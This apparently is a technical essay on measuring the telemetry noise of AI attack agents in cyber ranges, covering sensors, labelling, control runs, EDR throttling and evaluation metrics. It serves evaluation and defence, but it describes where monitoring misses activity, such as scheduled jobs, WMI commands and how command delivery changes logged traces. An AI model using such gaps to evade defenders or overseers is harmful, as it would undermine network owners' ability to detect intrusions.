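# Measuring how noisy an AI intrusion is from raw telemetry

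## What noise means in an intrusion and why alerts do not measure it

Noise means the traces an intrusion into a computer network causes that are observable to a stated set of sensors. Logging in to a server, starting a program, copying a file or probing a port can each cause a machine to write a record, which exists whether or not a security product reacts to it. Statistical scatter between repeated runs is called run-to-run variation, not noise.

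The attacker may now be an AI attack agent, a language model that plans and runs the steps of an intrusion through tools such as a command line. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and limits is called the harness. Evaluators usually test attack agents in a cyber range, a closed network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises, and score how far the agent gets. How much the agent disturbs the network is a separate measurement. The obvious baseline for both measurements is a human red teamer, a professional who attacks a network with its owner's permission to test it.

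### From an action to an alert

When an attacker tries to log in to a Windows server with the wrong password, Windows writes a record of the failure if the server's audit settings cover failed logins. The record includes the time, the account name and usually the address the attempt came from. It is an example of telemetry, the raw data that sensors record about processes, logins, files and network connections before any detection rule is applied. A network monitor may also log a connection between the two addresses, and the server that checks passwords for the whole network may log the failure, so one failed login can leave three records or none.

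Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, where it records this kind of activity and can raise alerts or block actions. Many organisations also collect records from their machines and network equipment in a central platform called a SIEM (security information and event management). *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes the usual division of work. The SIEM compares incoming telemetry with a library of detection rules and raises an alert when something matches. Human analysts in the security operations centre (SOC) then decide which alerts are real and what to do about them.

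A rule for wrong passwords might raise an alert when one address causes more than ten failed logins in five minutes. Under this rule, a single failure produces one record and no alert, while twelve failures from one address within five minutes produce twelve records and one alert. The alert has a severity, which determines whether it pages someone immediately or waits in a queue.

Traces can be lost at every stage. The audit setting may be off, or the machine may record the event locally and never pass it on. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran into the second problem with Microsoft's commercial EDR, Defender XDR, on an eight-machine range. Some events appeared in the local Windows logs but did not reliably reach the product's search interface, so they also pulled firewall and application-control events directly from each host.

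### Five measures of noise

An evaluator who wants to measure noise therefore starts from telemetry, and has to state which sensors wrote it. There are five measures to introduce, each with its own question:

- **Event counts:** how many records did the attacker's actions cause?
- **Failed attempts:** how many of those actions went wrong, for example logins that a server refused?
- **Scan breadth:** how many machines and services did the attacker probe?
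- **Anomaly scores:** how far did the activity depart from the baseline, meaning the telemetry the network produces in normal use?
- **Disk artifacts:** which files and other changes did the attacker leave on the machines?

The results for one run, kept separate, make up its noise profile. Adding them into a single score could make very different runs look alike, such as one where the agent probes every address in the network and writes nothing to disk, and one where it stays on a single host and fails a thousand logins.

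### Why the alert count depends on the rules

An alert count, which most defenders already have, depends on the rule set as well as on how noisy the attacker was. Let *a* be everything the attacker did, *S* the sensors and *R* the rule set. The sensors turn actions into records, *S(a)*, and the rules turn those records into alerts, *R(S(a))*. An event count is the number of records in *S(a)*, before any rules are applied, while an alert count is the number of alerts in *R(S(a))*.

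The twelve failed logins above trigger one alert when the threshold is ten and none when it is twenty. A rule that fires on every failure would produce twelve alerts for the same attack.

The number of alerts an attack triggers depends on the product's rules and the customer's settings, so two companies with the same product can get quite different counts for the same attack. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 analysis by Virkud and colleagues of the rules shipped with Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The rules covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker methods, and covering a technique did not guarantee catching a real attack that used it. Microsoft's endpoint product has more than 100 baseline policy settings, which would allow about 10<sup>30</sup> configurations even if each were an on-off switch. Microsoft advises customers to run each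 policy in audit mode for 30 days and add exclusions for their own business software before they let it block anything.

The number of alerts also depends on how a product groups events. Prinos and Brush note, citing earlier research, that EDR systems tend to split a multi-step attack into single-step alerts. Five alerts may therefore come from five separate malicious acts or from one attack whose steps the software failed to link.

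Alert counts also depend on earlier runs. In early trials on the eight-machine range, alerts from previous runs piled up and pushed the hosts into a high-risk state. Defender's automated response then locked lab accounts, isolated machines and killed the attack steps of NodeZero, the commercial penetration-testing system that played the attacker, before those steps could produce telemetry. Several consecutive runs came back nearly empty because the defence had cut the attack short, not because the attack was quiet. *R* had begun to change *a* itself. Prinos and Brush therefore cleared old alerts and reset risk scores after every experiment, though Defender's autonomous behaviour also varied during the evaluation. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection GData 2026* (2026) avoided the interference by setting the tested product to detect without blocking.

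### Two alerting systems in AISI's cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week sprint in 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used a range of models to look for weaknesses in its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. They worked in a staging copy with no real data, which was separate from the live platform but had identical detection systems and defences. The assumed attacker started with an ordinary researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine and tried to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

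The teams used three methods. First, a commercial coding agent read the source code as a security reviewer. This produced the most reports rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than rated or impossible to exploit in practice. Second, a model ran as an autonomous agent inside the staging environment. Third, a security researcher directed a model interactively, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand.

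The autonomous agent and the human-led work both found a non-obvious flaw in how the platform isolated its users. Exploiting it took five independent steps and gave an ordinary user access to other people's workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed this path. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

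This was a serious attack on a defended environment. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system, which scans the cloud environment from outside and has a lightweight sensor on the hosts, marked some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. It flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials (to take on another identity's access rights) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

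The agents triggered no alerts on the first system but did trigger some on the second. A team with only the first system would have counted zero alerts for activity that included repeated attempts to take credentials. However, the exercise does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the second system had its own sensor on the hosts, so *S* may have differed as well as *R*. AISI also gives no counts of records or attempts, so we can't tell how noisy the agents were by any raw measure or how much of their activity the better system missed.

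### The case for alerts

Alerts still belong in an evaluation because defenders act on them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders. In one scenario, the defender detected the attack through its SIEM at 32 minutes and had fully contained it at 48. No one could have predicted this from an event count alone.

Most raw records, by contrast, never reach a person, and even the alerts are too numerous to read carefully. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of SOC alert logs by Yang and colleagues, who found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day, were tied to true attacks. If no rule flags a trace, it is unlikely to help anyone stop an intrusion in progress, even if it is obvious in the logs. A network owner who wants to know whether they would have caught an intrusion therefore needs to know about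 alerts, and probably their severity.

SANS, a security training organisation, describes an AI agent that spent four days inside a real company's production network. The security team said afterwards that there had been alerts but that "they did not rise to the right level". No single event was severe enough to page the on-call analyst, so a count of pages would have been zero even though a count of alerts would not. The story is an anecdote, since SANS does not name the company and uses it to promote its courses, but it is ordinary for alerts to be too minor to page anyone.

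Freezing the rules would let an evaluator compare attackers by alert count without changes in *R* affecting the result, but rules mostly describe attacks that defenders have met before. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as a lesson from one of its advisories that a "known-bad" approach to detection hampered the detection of other techniques, and it recommends establishing baselines of normal traffic, program execution and logins. A frozen rule set full of signatures for well-known red-team tools might score a human who uses them as noisier than an agent that writes its own, even if both left the same number of records. The ranking could be reversed if the agent used the well-known tools instead, so the alert count alone cannot show whether an attacker was noisier or just used tools the rules recognize.

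It is sensible to report both raw measures, which describe what the attacker did to the network, and alerts, which describe what a particular defence flagged. AV-Comparatives already does something like this in its product report, which separates attack steps that raised an alert from steps that left only telemetry, which an analyst could find by threat hunting (deliberately searching the records). The gap between the two may shrink if software reads more of the raw telemetry, because traces that used to go unread will start to matter during an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports advice from AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI can help defenders triage alerts and find patterns across diverse logs.

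Raw measures still depend partly on the defence, because they remove *R* but keep *S*. Karantzas and Patsakis, in another study that Prinos and Brush cite, ran four attack scenarios against eleven commercial EDR products and found that most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. An evaluator who relies on a product that logs nothing has nothing to count. Likewise, a range with no file monitoring will show no disk artifacts, whatever the attacker wrote to disk. A count of zero is therefore informative only when it is reported with a list of the sensors and their logging settings.

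### Noise when the attacker has no reason to be quiet

A noise figure also depends on what the agent was trying to do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes testing Anthropic's model on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. But AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and there was no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts.

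An agent in that position has no reason to prefer a quiet route to a loud one. Its runs show how much noise it makes by default, which could be very different from how much it would make if it tried to be quiet. Loud runs on such a range therefore do not prove that the model is incapable of stealth, nor do quiet runs prove that it was trying to avoid detection.

The caveat continued to apply for some time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeats it for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* still describes the simulated networks as undefended and lists active defences among the planned additions.

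By December 2026 part of that plan was in place. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range ran automated endpoint protection but had no SOC and no incident response by humans or AI.

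That only partly changes the incentives. Endpoint protection can stop a step and force the agent to find another way, so some loud actions may now set it back. An alert that blocks nothing still has no consequence for the agent, because nobody is there to follow it up. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and the median GPT-6 Astra run 42.6 hours, which would give an analyst on a staffed network a long time to notice something. Zorz also reports that the agents were given only their objective, to recover the password hash of an administrator account, so they were not asked to be quiet. Noise from a Zero Energy run would therefore still be mostly default noise, altered somewhat by whatever the protection software stopped.

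A model that gets better at finishing attacks may not improve as much at avoiding defences. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores the two separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These success rates do not measure how many telemetry records an attack produces, since a model could earn the same rate with a hundred records per run or a hundred thousand.

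## Recording a run and separating the attacker's events from the rest

Even an idle range keeps writing records, so an evaluator who wants an event count has to record everything and then decide which records the attacker caused. The name for that decision is labelling. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the list of sensors and their logging settings.
2. Synchronise the clocks.
3. Take a control run, in which the same range runs for the same time with no attacker in it.
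4. Reset the range.
5. Record the attack.
6. Store the attack agent's own action log.
7. Label the records.

The examples from here on use two invented runs, A and B. Each lasts six hours on the same range of 20 hosts. The range has eight milestones, which are defined intermediate goals such as gaining control of a given host. The attacker reaches all eight in run A and two in run B. The sensors write 260,000 records during run A, most of them unrelated to the attack.

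### Choosing the sensors

Five sources cover most of what an evaluator needs, and each has gaps that another can partly fill.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Host process logs | Programs starting, with the parent process, the account and often the full command | Work done inside a program that is already running |
| Authentication logs | Successful and failed logins, with account, time and usually source address | Who is really using a valid account, and most of what they do after logging in |
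| Flow records | Which addresses connected, when, on which port and how much data passed | The content of the traffic, and usually the process behind it |
| Packet capture | All traffic that passes the capture point | The content of encrypted traffic without the keys, and anything that stays on one host |
| Disk snapshots | Files and settings present at the moment of the copy | Files created and deleted between two copies, and anything held only in memory |

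How much these gaps matter depends on how the attacker works. In *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) ran seven scripted attack scenarios on a small Linux company network and collected data from 18 sources. Of the 243 attack steps, 115 left a recognisable piece of the attacker's command in the Linux audit logs, and 5 more left one only in another log. This test was generous, since a single matching word from the command was enough to count. Another 78 steps produced records that did not mention the command, and the remaining 45 produced no records that survived the filtering.

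The same command can leave different traces depending on how the attacker runs it. One command in these scenarios prints the file of password hashes. When the attacker typed it into a remote desktop session, the audit logs contained the whole command. When an implant (a program planted on the host for remote control) ran it, the audit logs contained the file name but not the command. When it ran through a reverse shell (a command line that the victim's machine opens back to the attacker), the command appeared in the authentication log. An agent could therefore change its event count by changing how it issues commands.

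The number of indicators can differ widely between sources. *Signals and Symptoms* (2025) reports 2 indicators of one attack on a railway cyber range in the disk image, 13 in the memory image and 14 in the network capture. An evaluator with only the disk image would have had very little evidence to work with.

The list should also name any host without a sensor. In *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), a dataset from a cyber range run by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, the attacker always starts from a machine with no monitoring software, so whatever it does locally there is missing from the host records. The list should also include the logging settings, because they can multiply the event count even when the attack stays the same.

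### Clocks, control runs and resets

Labelling often relies on timestamps, so the clocks on the hosts, the network sensors and the attacker's machine need to be synchronized. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) describes capturing system, network and browser logs simultaneously and converting their timestamps to one format. This makes the logs comparable but doesn't correct timestamps from a clock that was wrong. To check the clocks, the evaluator can send a harmless marked command to every host at the start and end of a run, then compare the times recorded in the logs with the times it was sent.

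*Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues, 2021) presents SOCBED, a simulated company network with automatic tests of time synchronisation and logging. These tests are worth repeating after every change to the range, because a broken log forwarder can make a noisy attacker look quiet.

The control run needs the same background activity as the attack run, including any simulated users. The FOI team recorded several two-hour periods without an attacker, some with simulated users and some without. They mapped alerts to attack steps, so every step reported in these periods was a false positive. The average false positive rate per time step was 1.7% for each attack step without users and 3.3% with them. These rates are based on alerts rather than raw records, but they suggest that a control run without the users would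 have been a poor guide to the background.

One control run is not enough either. Uetz and colleagues ran an experiment 40 times, on two laptops and with two logging configurations. Every run started from saved snapshots, and scripts performed both the attack and the user activity. The counts of some Windows event types still varied considerably between runs, because operating systems run their own background processes and scheduled tasks. Even the alerts caused by the attack varied slightly. The researchers suspected that small performance differences made the network sensor drop a different share of packets each time.

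Resetting removes whatever the previous attacker left behind. Landauer and colleagues rebuilt their whole network from code for each simulation and waited 15 minutes before attacking, so that start-up records would not mix with the attack. The FOI team restored a snapshot and waited half an hour. The control run needs the same reset and wait. Otherwise, subtracting it will leave the machines' start-up activity in the attack's total or remove that activity twice. Several control runs are better spread among the attack runs than all done on the first day, because a slow change in the range will then show up in the controls.

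### Recording the attack and keeping the action log

The recording should keep the raw records, since even a filter that seems sensible may remove part of the attack. It should also continue for a while after the agent stops, because a scheduled task the agent created may not have run yet.

The harness writes a log of the agent's actions, which is a separate source of data. The harness in *Cyber-Agent-Flow* (Acosta, Nazim and colleagues, 2026) stores the prompts, the model's responses, each tool call, the output of each command and the timing. An evaluator can use such a log to see what the agent attempted even where no sensor on the range recorded it.

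Counting the actions in a log doesn't measure noise, though, because one tool call can start a scan that sends thousands of probes, while another can fail on the attacker's own machine and never touch the target. Acosta and colleagues saw their agent issue commands meant for one program while it was working in another, and some of these failed before they could affect the network. These observations come from a single run, but they show why actions and records need separate counts.

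The log should be stored where the agent cannot write to it. The FOI range keeps its attack tool's log on a control network, separate from the event data that the defenders receive. When the attacker is an AI agent with a command line, this separation also protects the log, which the agent could otherwise delete or overwrite, even by accident.

### Subtracting a control run

The simplest way to estimate the attacker's share is to subtract the normal activity. Suppose the control runs for the 20-host range average 248,000 records, with a standard deviation of 9,000. Run A's window holds 260,000, so the estimate is

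260,000 − 248,000 = 12,000 records.

The error is nearly as large as the estimate. Run A has its own background activity, which varies from run to run just as the controls do, and the control mean is uncertain as well. With *n* control runs the standard error of the difference is

9,000 × √(1 + 1/*n*).

With ten control runs, the standard error is about 9,400. The range two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about −7,000 to 31,000, so the subtraction can't show that the attacker caused any records. More control runs would barely reduce the error, because variation in run A's own background keeps it from falling below 9,000. Repeating the attack would reduce it, provided the agent does much the same thing each time.

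The subtraction also assumes that the attack doesn't change the background records. The estimate falls if the attacker crashes a server, because the server's ordinary records stop, and it rises if a defence product reacts by scanning every host. Because the method compares only totals, it doesn't identify which records are the attacker's and can't be used to find out which part of the attack was noisy.

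Landauer and colleagues used a version that labels individual records. They took the ten minutes before each attack as a reference and stripped out timestamps, counters and random values. They then deleted every record from the attack period that was identical to one in the reference. The remaining records clustered around the attack steps, although the team had to filter the audit logs further by hand.

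They acknowledge that the method can delete real attack records that look the same as normal ones, so filtering may have removed the records for some of the 45 steps that have none. The method probably worked as well as it did because the network was idle. A ten-minute reference period is too short to catch an hourly job, which would then look like part of the attack. On a range with busy simulated administrators, a longer reference period would capture more background activity but also more of the commands that attackers use.

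### Tracing descent and source address

The operating system can record which process started each new one. An evaluator who knows the attacker's first process can trace all its descendants and label everything they did as the attacker's.

Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues (2025), in *LMDG*, automated this on a Windows range of 25 virtual machines. Their attack tool, Caldera, controls small programs on the compromised hosts. The evaluator gives the labelling software each program's process number and the start and end time of each attack step. The software then uses the Windows process-creation records to build a tree of all the program's descendants within that time, and labels every log record from a process in the tree with that attack step. It labels network connections the same way, using the process numbers in the Windows firewall records.

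In run A, this kind of tracing labels 11,300 records. Subtraction gave a similar count of 12,000, but the agreement means little because the subtraction was also compatible with 2,000 or 25,000. The tracing count is preferable because an evaluator can open any of the labeled records and check why it has its label.

Mabrouk and colleagues argue that process tracing is the most accurate of the automatic methods. It does depend on knowing where every tree begins, and attackers have ordinary ways of starting work outside their own tree:

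- **Background jobs.** In several of Landauer and colleagues' scenarios the attacker adds a command to a script that the Linux scheduler, cron, runs regularly. When the job runs, its parent is cron and not the attacker's shell. One such job collects and sends out data every ten minutes, so a tracing method that misses its start also misses every later repetition.
- **Management tools.** Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) lets an administrator run a command on another machine. The new process on that machine descends from a Windows service. The simulated administrator on the FOI range occasionally uses WMI and PsExec, another remote command tool, so an evaluator can't label all such activity as hostile.

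*On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) compares ways of labelling malicious traffic in OpTC, a large public recording, from the US defence research agency DARPA, of attacks on a Windows network. Labelling all traffic from compromised hosts as malicious gives about 25,000 malicious network flows, which is too many because those hosts also carry legitimate traffic. Labelling only traffic from the attacker's processes and their descendants gives 563, which is too few because Windows attributed some malicious flows to svchost.exe, a standard process that runs system services and was not one of those descendants. The paper proposes a combined method, which gives a count between the two.

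The host-based count is a form of labelling by source address, which works best at the edge of the network. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), the attack machines and the generator of normal web traffic have different addresses, so the address in a web request is enough to label it. Once an attacker moves to an employee's workstation and attacks from there, the attacker and the employee share an address, so it can't be used to tell their events apart.

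Shared accounts cause the same problem in authentication logs. If the attacker logs in with a stolen administrator password while the simulated administrator is also working, both sets of logins appear under the same account name. The source address may still distinguish them, unless the attacker is using the administrator's machine. An evaluator can avoid some of this overlap by giving the simulated users accounts that the attacker cannot obtain, though this makes the range less realistic.

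### Matching the action log to telemetry

The remaining method starts from the agent's action log. For each entry, the evaluator searches the target host's records from around that time for any that fit the command, account or address. This can recover activity that process tracing misses, such as a WMI command whose process descends from a Windows service.

Time alone is rarely enough to separate the attacker's records from the background. The 248,000 background records in the example come to about 0.57 per host per second, so a ten-second window on one host contains about six on average, and a two-minute window about 69. If the evaluator labels everything in the window as the attacker's, that many background records are mislabeled for each action.

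*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem. The researchers recorded the time of each attack step and allowed no other deliberate user activity at the time. Landauer and colleagues also left at least 15 seconds between steps so that delayed records from one step would not overlap with the next. Neither measure suits a test of an AI agent on a busy range. Making the agent wait would change the timing of its attack, which may be part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

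Clock drift makes the time window harder to choose. If a host's clock is eight seconds slow, a window of five seconds either side of an action will miss the matching record and may pick up an unrelated one. A window of 15 seconds either side finds the right record but also about 17 background records, so the content has to match as well. Scheduled jobs are also hard to match by time, because the action log shows when the agent created the job but usually not when it later ran.

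The methods work better together in practice. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how Majorczyk and colleagues relabelled OpTC using the red team's notes, the process numbers of its tools and their children, the addresses of its control servers, and links between host and network records. For run A, the evaluator could start with the 11,300 records from process tracing and then check the action log for steps with no labelled records. Some of those steps will have produced no records. Others will lead to a scheduled job or remote command whose process tree has to be traced separately, which will raise the count of labelled records.

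*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) ran this kind of check on another widely used set of DARPA recordings. It compared the most comprehensive available labels with the official reports of the exercises and found that the labels omitted several documented attacks, including a phishing email with an executable attachment. The comparison added a total of 21 malicious items, such as processes and files, to the labels for three recordings.

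The choice of labels can determine the result. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scores the same saved output from one intrusion detector, MAGIC, against two published sets of labels. Precision, the share of flagged items that the labels mark as malicious, is 0.944 with one set and below 0.001 with the other. The comparison does not establish which labels are right, but it shows that a noise count means almost nothing without a stated labelling method.

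Using detection rules to identify the attacker's events is a shortcut that is particularly unsuitable for measuring noise. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether AI models can find malicious events in 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records, and derives the correct answers from Sigma rules, a public format for detection rules. This gives a defender something definite to look for, but an evaluator who measured noise this way would count only the events that match the rules, even though the records are raw.

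### A commercial EDR product as the sensor

Prinos and Brush compared two AI models that choose security settings for Microsoft Defender XDR. Their study is at least as useful for judging Defender as a measuring instrument as it is for comparing the models. The attacker, NodeZero, is a product of Horizon3.ai, where both authors work. They ran 20 attacks over nine days on their eight-host lab and collected 2,388 attacker events and about 207,000 Defender alerts. Each of the four pairs of trials shared an opening run with none of the selectable policies deployed, and each model then chose policies over one to three further attacks.

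Two of Defender's rules appeared throughout. One is meant to stop programs stealing credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The other blocks commands launched through PsExec or WMI. For these rules, Defender's search interface reports each process only once an hour, with the time of the first occurrence, so the evaluator sees one record even if a process triggers a rule 50 times in that hour.

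The timing was no better. Neither rule produced a record within 60 seconds of a matching NodeZero action, and the median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. Matching records to actions by time does not work with delays that long, because a 24-minute window on a single host in the invented range would include more than 800 background records.

The credential-theft rule fired 55 times, against 370 attempts by NodeZero to dump credentials. Svchost.exe triggered 38 of the 55 records, Microsoft's cloud management software triggered 4, and other system processes triggered the rest. Prinos and Brush conclude that the rule fired mostly on benign Windows activity, which would mean that 15% (55 out of 370) is not its detection rate. They are probably right, although the OpTC flows show that svchost.exe can also carry out work for an attacker. The PsExec and WMI rule did much better, firing 47 times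 against 66 relevant actions, mostly on processes that NodeZero had started or on its own implants.

NodeZero's log was also used to check for records missing from Defender's data. The log contained 15 actions in which the attack program reached the target but something prevented it from running. For 13 of these, Defender's data showed a named block on the same host within five minutes. It showed nothing for the other two. With only 15 cases, the true share of missing interventions could be from about 2% to 40%. Some of the 13 matches may also be coincidences, because the run had hundreds of blocks and five minutes is a wide window.

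Defender's behaviour also changed during the study. Its automated response can contain a user account, which means blocking that account's access to other machines. The first run, on 18 May, produced 111 containment events. Another run on 20 May, in the same lab with the same configuration, produced 991. An evaluator who measured noise by containment events would have concluded that NodeZero had become about nine times as noisy in two days.

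The number of correlated events, which come from joining NodeZero's steps to Defender's records, was also unstable. In the opening runs of the four pairs it was 1,790, 1,475, 3,479 and 3,136. This difference of more than a factor of two may not be just run-to-run variation, because Prinos and Brush changed their procedure between the second and third pairs. They did the full cleanup of alerts, isolated machines and risk scores between runs only after that change. Restoring the lab machines alone would not have reset these records, because they are in Microsoft's cloud.

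The two runs before the cleanup average about 1,630 correlated events, and the two after it average about 3,310. The cleanup may have caused the increase by letting NodeZero get further before Defender interfered. But Defender also had more time to change before the later runs, and NodeZero doesn't take exactly the same path each time. Two runs on each side are too few to separate these explanations.

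A later trial makes the cleanup explanation less convincing. In the fourth pair, one model's only choice was to disable a protection that was already disabled by default. Containment events still rose from 71 in the first run to 924 in the second, but correlated events also rose slightly, from 3,136 to 3,377. If containment had reduced the event count in the early runs, it would probably have done so here too. The trial also shows that the cleanup did not make Defender's behaviour stable.

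These results come from one lab, one attacker and one product, so the numbers won't carry over to other EDR software. The throttling is a documented feature, however, and it is reasonable for analysts who don't want repeated messages. An evaluator should take event counts from sensors that do not throttle, such as Windows event logs collected directly from each host, and check them against the attacker's own log. EDR records are still useful for showing how the product responded. If they are the only telemetry available, the evaluator should label the count as a count of EDR records and report the throttling rules and cleanup procedure with it.

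## Counting events and choosing a denominator

Run A left 11,300 labelled records, but another evaluator could get a very different number for the same attack. For example, an agent's single tool call might log in to a server and run a script there that starts 40 programs, which open 200 connections in total. Depending on the unit, this is one agent action, one login session, 40 process starts or 200 connections. The number of records depends on what the sensors log about each of these.

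Process starts, login attempts, connections and file changes are the most useful units to count, because they are occurrences on the range itself. Counts of agent actions depend on how the harness divides up the work, and counts of records depend on the logging settings. An event will therefore mean one occurrence on the range, however many records the sensors write about it. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which counted records.

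### How logging settings change the count

Red Hat's *Auditing the system* works through an example with auditd, the Linux audit service. An administrator adds a rule that logs every attempt to read or modify one configuration file. A user then runs a command to print the file, and the system denies access. auditd logs one event made up of four records: the system call, the working directory, the file path and the full command line. All four share a timestamp and serial number. In Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files*, which covers an older release, the same command produces only three records, without the one for the command line. An evaluator who counted records could therefore measure a third more noise from the same command after a software upgrade. Without a rule covering the file, the command would produce no records.

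The range is much wider on Windows. Sysmon, Microsoft's detailed logging tool, has separate record types for a process starting, a process ending, a network connection and the loading of a library (a file of shared code). Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* says connection logging is off by default because of its volume. EventSentry's *Event ID 7* says library logging is also off by default. According to *Image Loading*, a guide to that setting, Windows programs routinely load dozens or hundreds of libraries, so logging them all can produce millions of records a day.

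Suppose a program loads 80 libraries, opens one connection and exits. Sysmon records one event if it logs only process starts, three if it also logs process ends and connections, and 83 if it logs library loads as well.

A setting like this can reverse a comparison. Suppose run A has 11,300 records and 2,200 process starts, run B has 5,650 records and 3,000 process starts, and each process loads 80 libraries. Logging library loads would add 176,000 records to run A and 240,000 to run B. Run B would then have about 31% more records than run A instead of half as many, although neither attacker did anything differently.

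### Rules for collapsing and reporting

Three rules remove most of the double counting:

1. Merge records that describe the same occurrence. For auditd, these are records from one host with the same timestamp and serial number.
2. Keep genuine repeats. Fifty failed logins are fifty events, even if the records are identical apart from the time. An EDR product that throttles its records has already broken this rule.
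3. Choose one sensor for each kind of event. If a server and the machine that checks its passwords both log a failed login, count it from only one of them.

We assume that the 11,300 records in run A already follow these rules, with one record per event, so run A has 11,300 events. Run B has 5,650.

The total should come with a breakdown by sensor and by phase of the attack. Run A's might look like this:

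| Phase | Process starts (host logs) | Logins (authentication logs) | Connections (flow records) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding targets | 150 | 50 | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| Moving between hosts | 900 | 650 | 900 | 2,450 |
| Collecting data | 1,150 | 200 | 300 | 1,650 |
| Total | 2,200 | 900 | 8,200 | 11,300 |

Connections made while looking for targets account for 62% of run A's events, so its total mostly measures scanning. The evaluator should assign each event to a phase by the purpose of the action that produced it rather than by when it occurred, because an attacker may look for targets again from every new host.

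A small change in an overall figure can hide larger changes in its parts. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests how well AI models investigate attacks when some logs are missing. When the models had only endpoint logs instead of the full set, the share of attack actions they covered fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions they had covered before no longer had sufficient support, even though the remaining logs still contained the evidence. A noise total could similarly stay flat while one sensor's count falls and another's rises.

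### What recent evaluations count

Recent evaluations of security agents often measure how much work the agent does rather than the traces it leaves. In the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 32% of papers report cost or token use, 21% report steps to completion and 10% report iteration counts. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) logs every interaction between its agent and a test network, and summarises the commands with a mean and a deviation.

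*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models by what they achieve at a given cost. For offensive tasks, it used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with an average of 20.6 tool calls per attempt, and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with 144.7. The paper did not measure the telemetry these calls produced. DeepSeek made seven times as many calls but may not have been seven times as noisy, because some Cybench challenges involve cryptography or reverse engineering, which an agent can do without touching another machine.

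SOLVE+, a scoring system from the security company Irregular, includes stealth but doesn't measure noise either. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* explains that the authors of a test scenario score its difficulty for humans before they test any model. They divide the scenario into steps and score each step on five capabilities, one of which is operational security, roughly the skill of staying hidden. If the scores are *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>5</sub>, the step's difficulty is

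ln(e<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*c*<sub>5</sub></sup> − 4).

The hardest capability mostly determines the result. A step with 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and zero for the rest scores 3.2. Planning is a sixth capability, scored once for the whole scenario. The result describes the scenario, not the run, so it is the same for a run with a thousand events as for one with a hundred thousand. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage scenarios from the company Irregular, does record how models behave, but the metrics it names are failures such as wrong branches, dead ends and impossible steps, not event counts.

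*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) scores the stealth of individual runs. Three AI models read the agent's full action log and judge it against a written rubric for the task, which may cover unnecessary requests, leaked credentials or other lapses. The judges agreed unanimously on 87.9% of runs. This shows that they apply the rubrics consistently, but not that their judgments are correct, and Dawson and Wood leave comparisons with human experts and EDR products to future work. Because the score comes from the action log, it can't be converted into a number of events.

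### Choosing a denominator

Suppose that runs A and B both last six hours. Run A causes twice as many events as run B, but it also reaches eight milestones to run B's two. Run A takes 565 agent actions and reaches 10 hosts, while run B takes 1,130 actions and reaches 5 hosts.

| Events per | Run A | Run B | What the measure rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Run | 11,300 | 5,650 | Stopping early |
| Hour | 1,883 | 942 | Working slowly |
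| Agent action | 20 | 5 | Splitting work into many small actions |
| Host reached | 1,130 | 1,130 | Reaching hosts the attack doesn't need |
| Milestone | 1,412 | 2,825 | Making progress, or stopping after the easy part |

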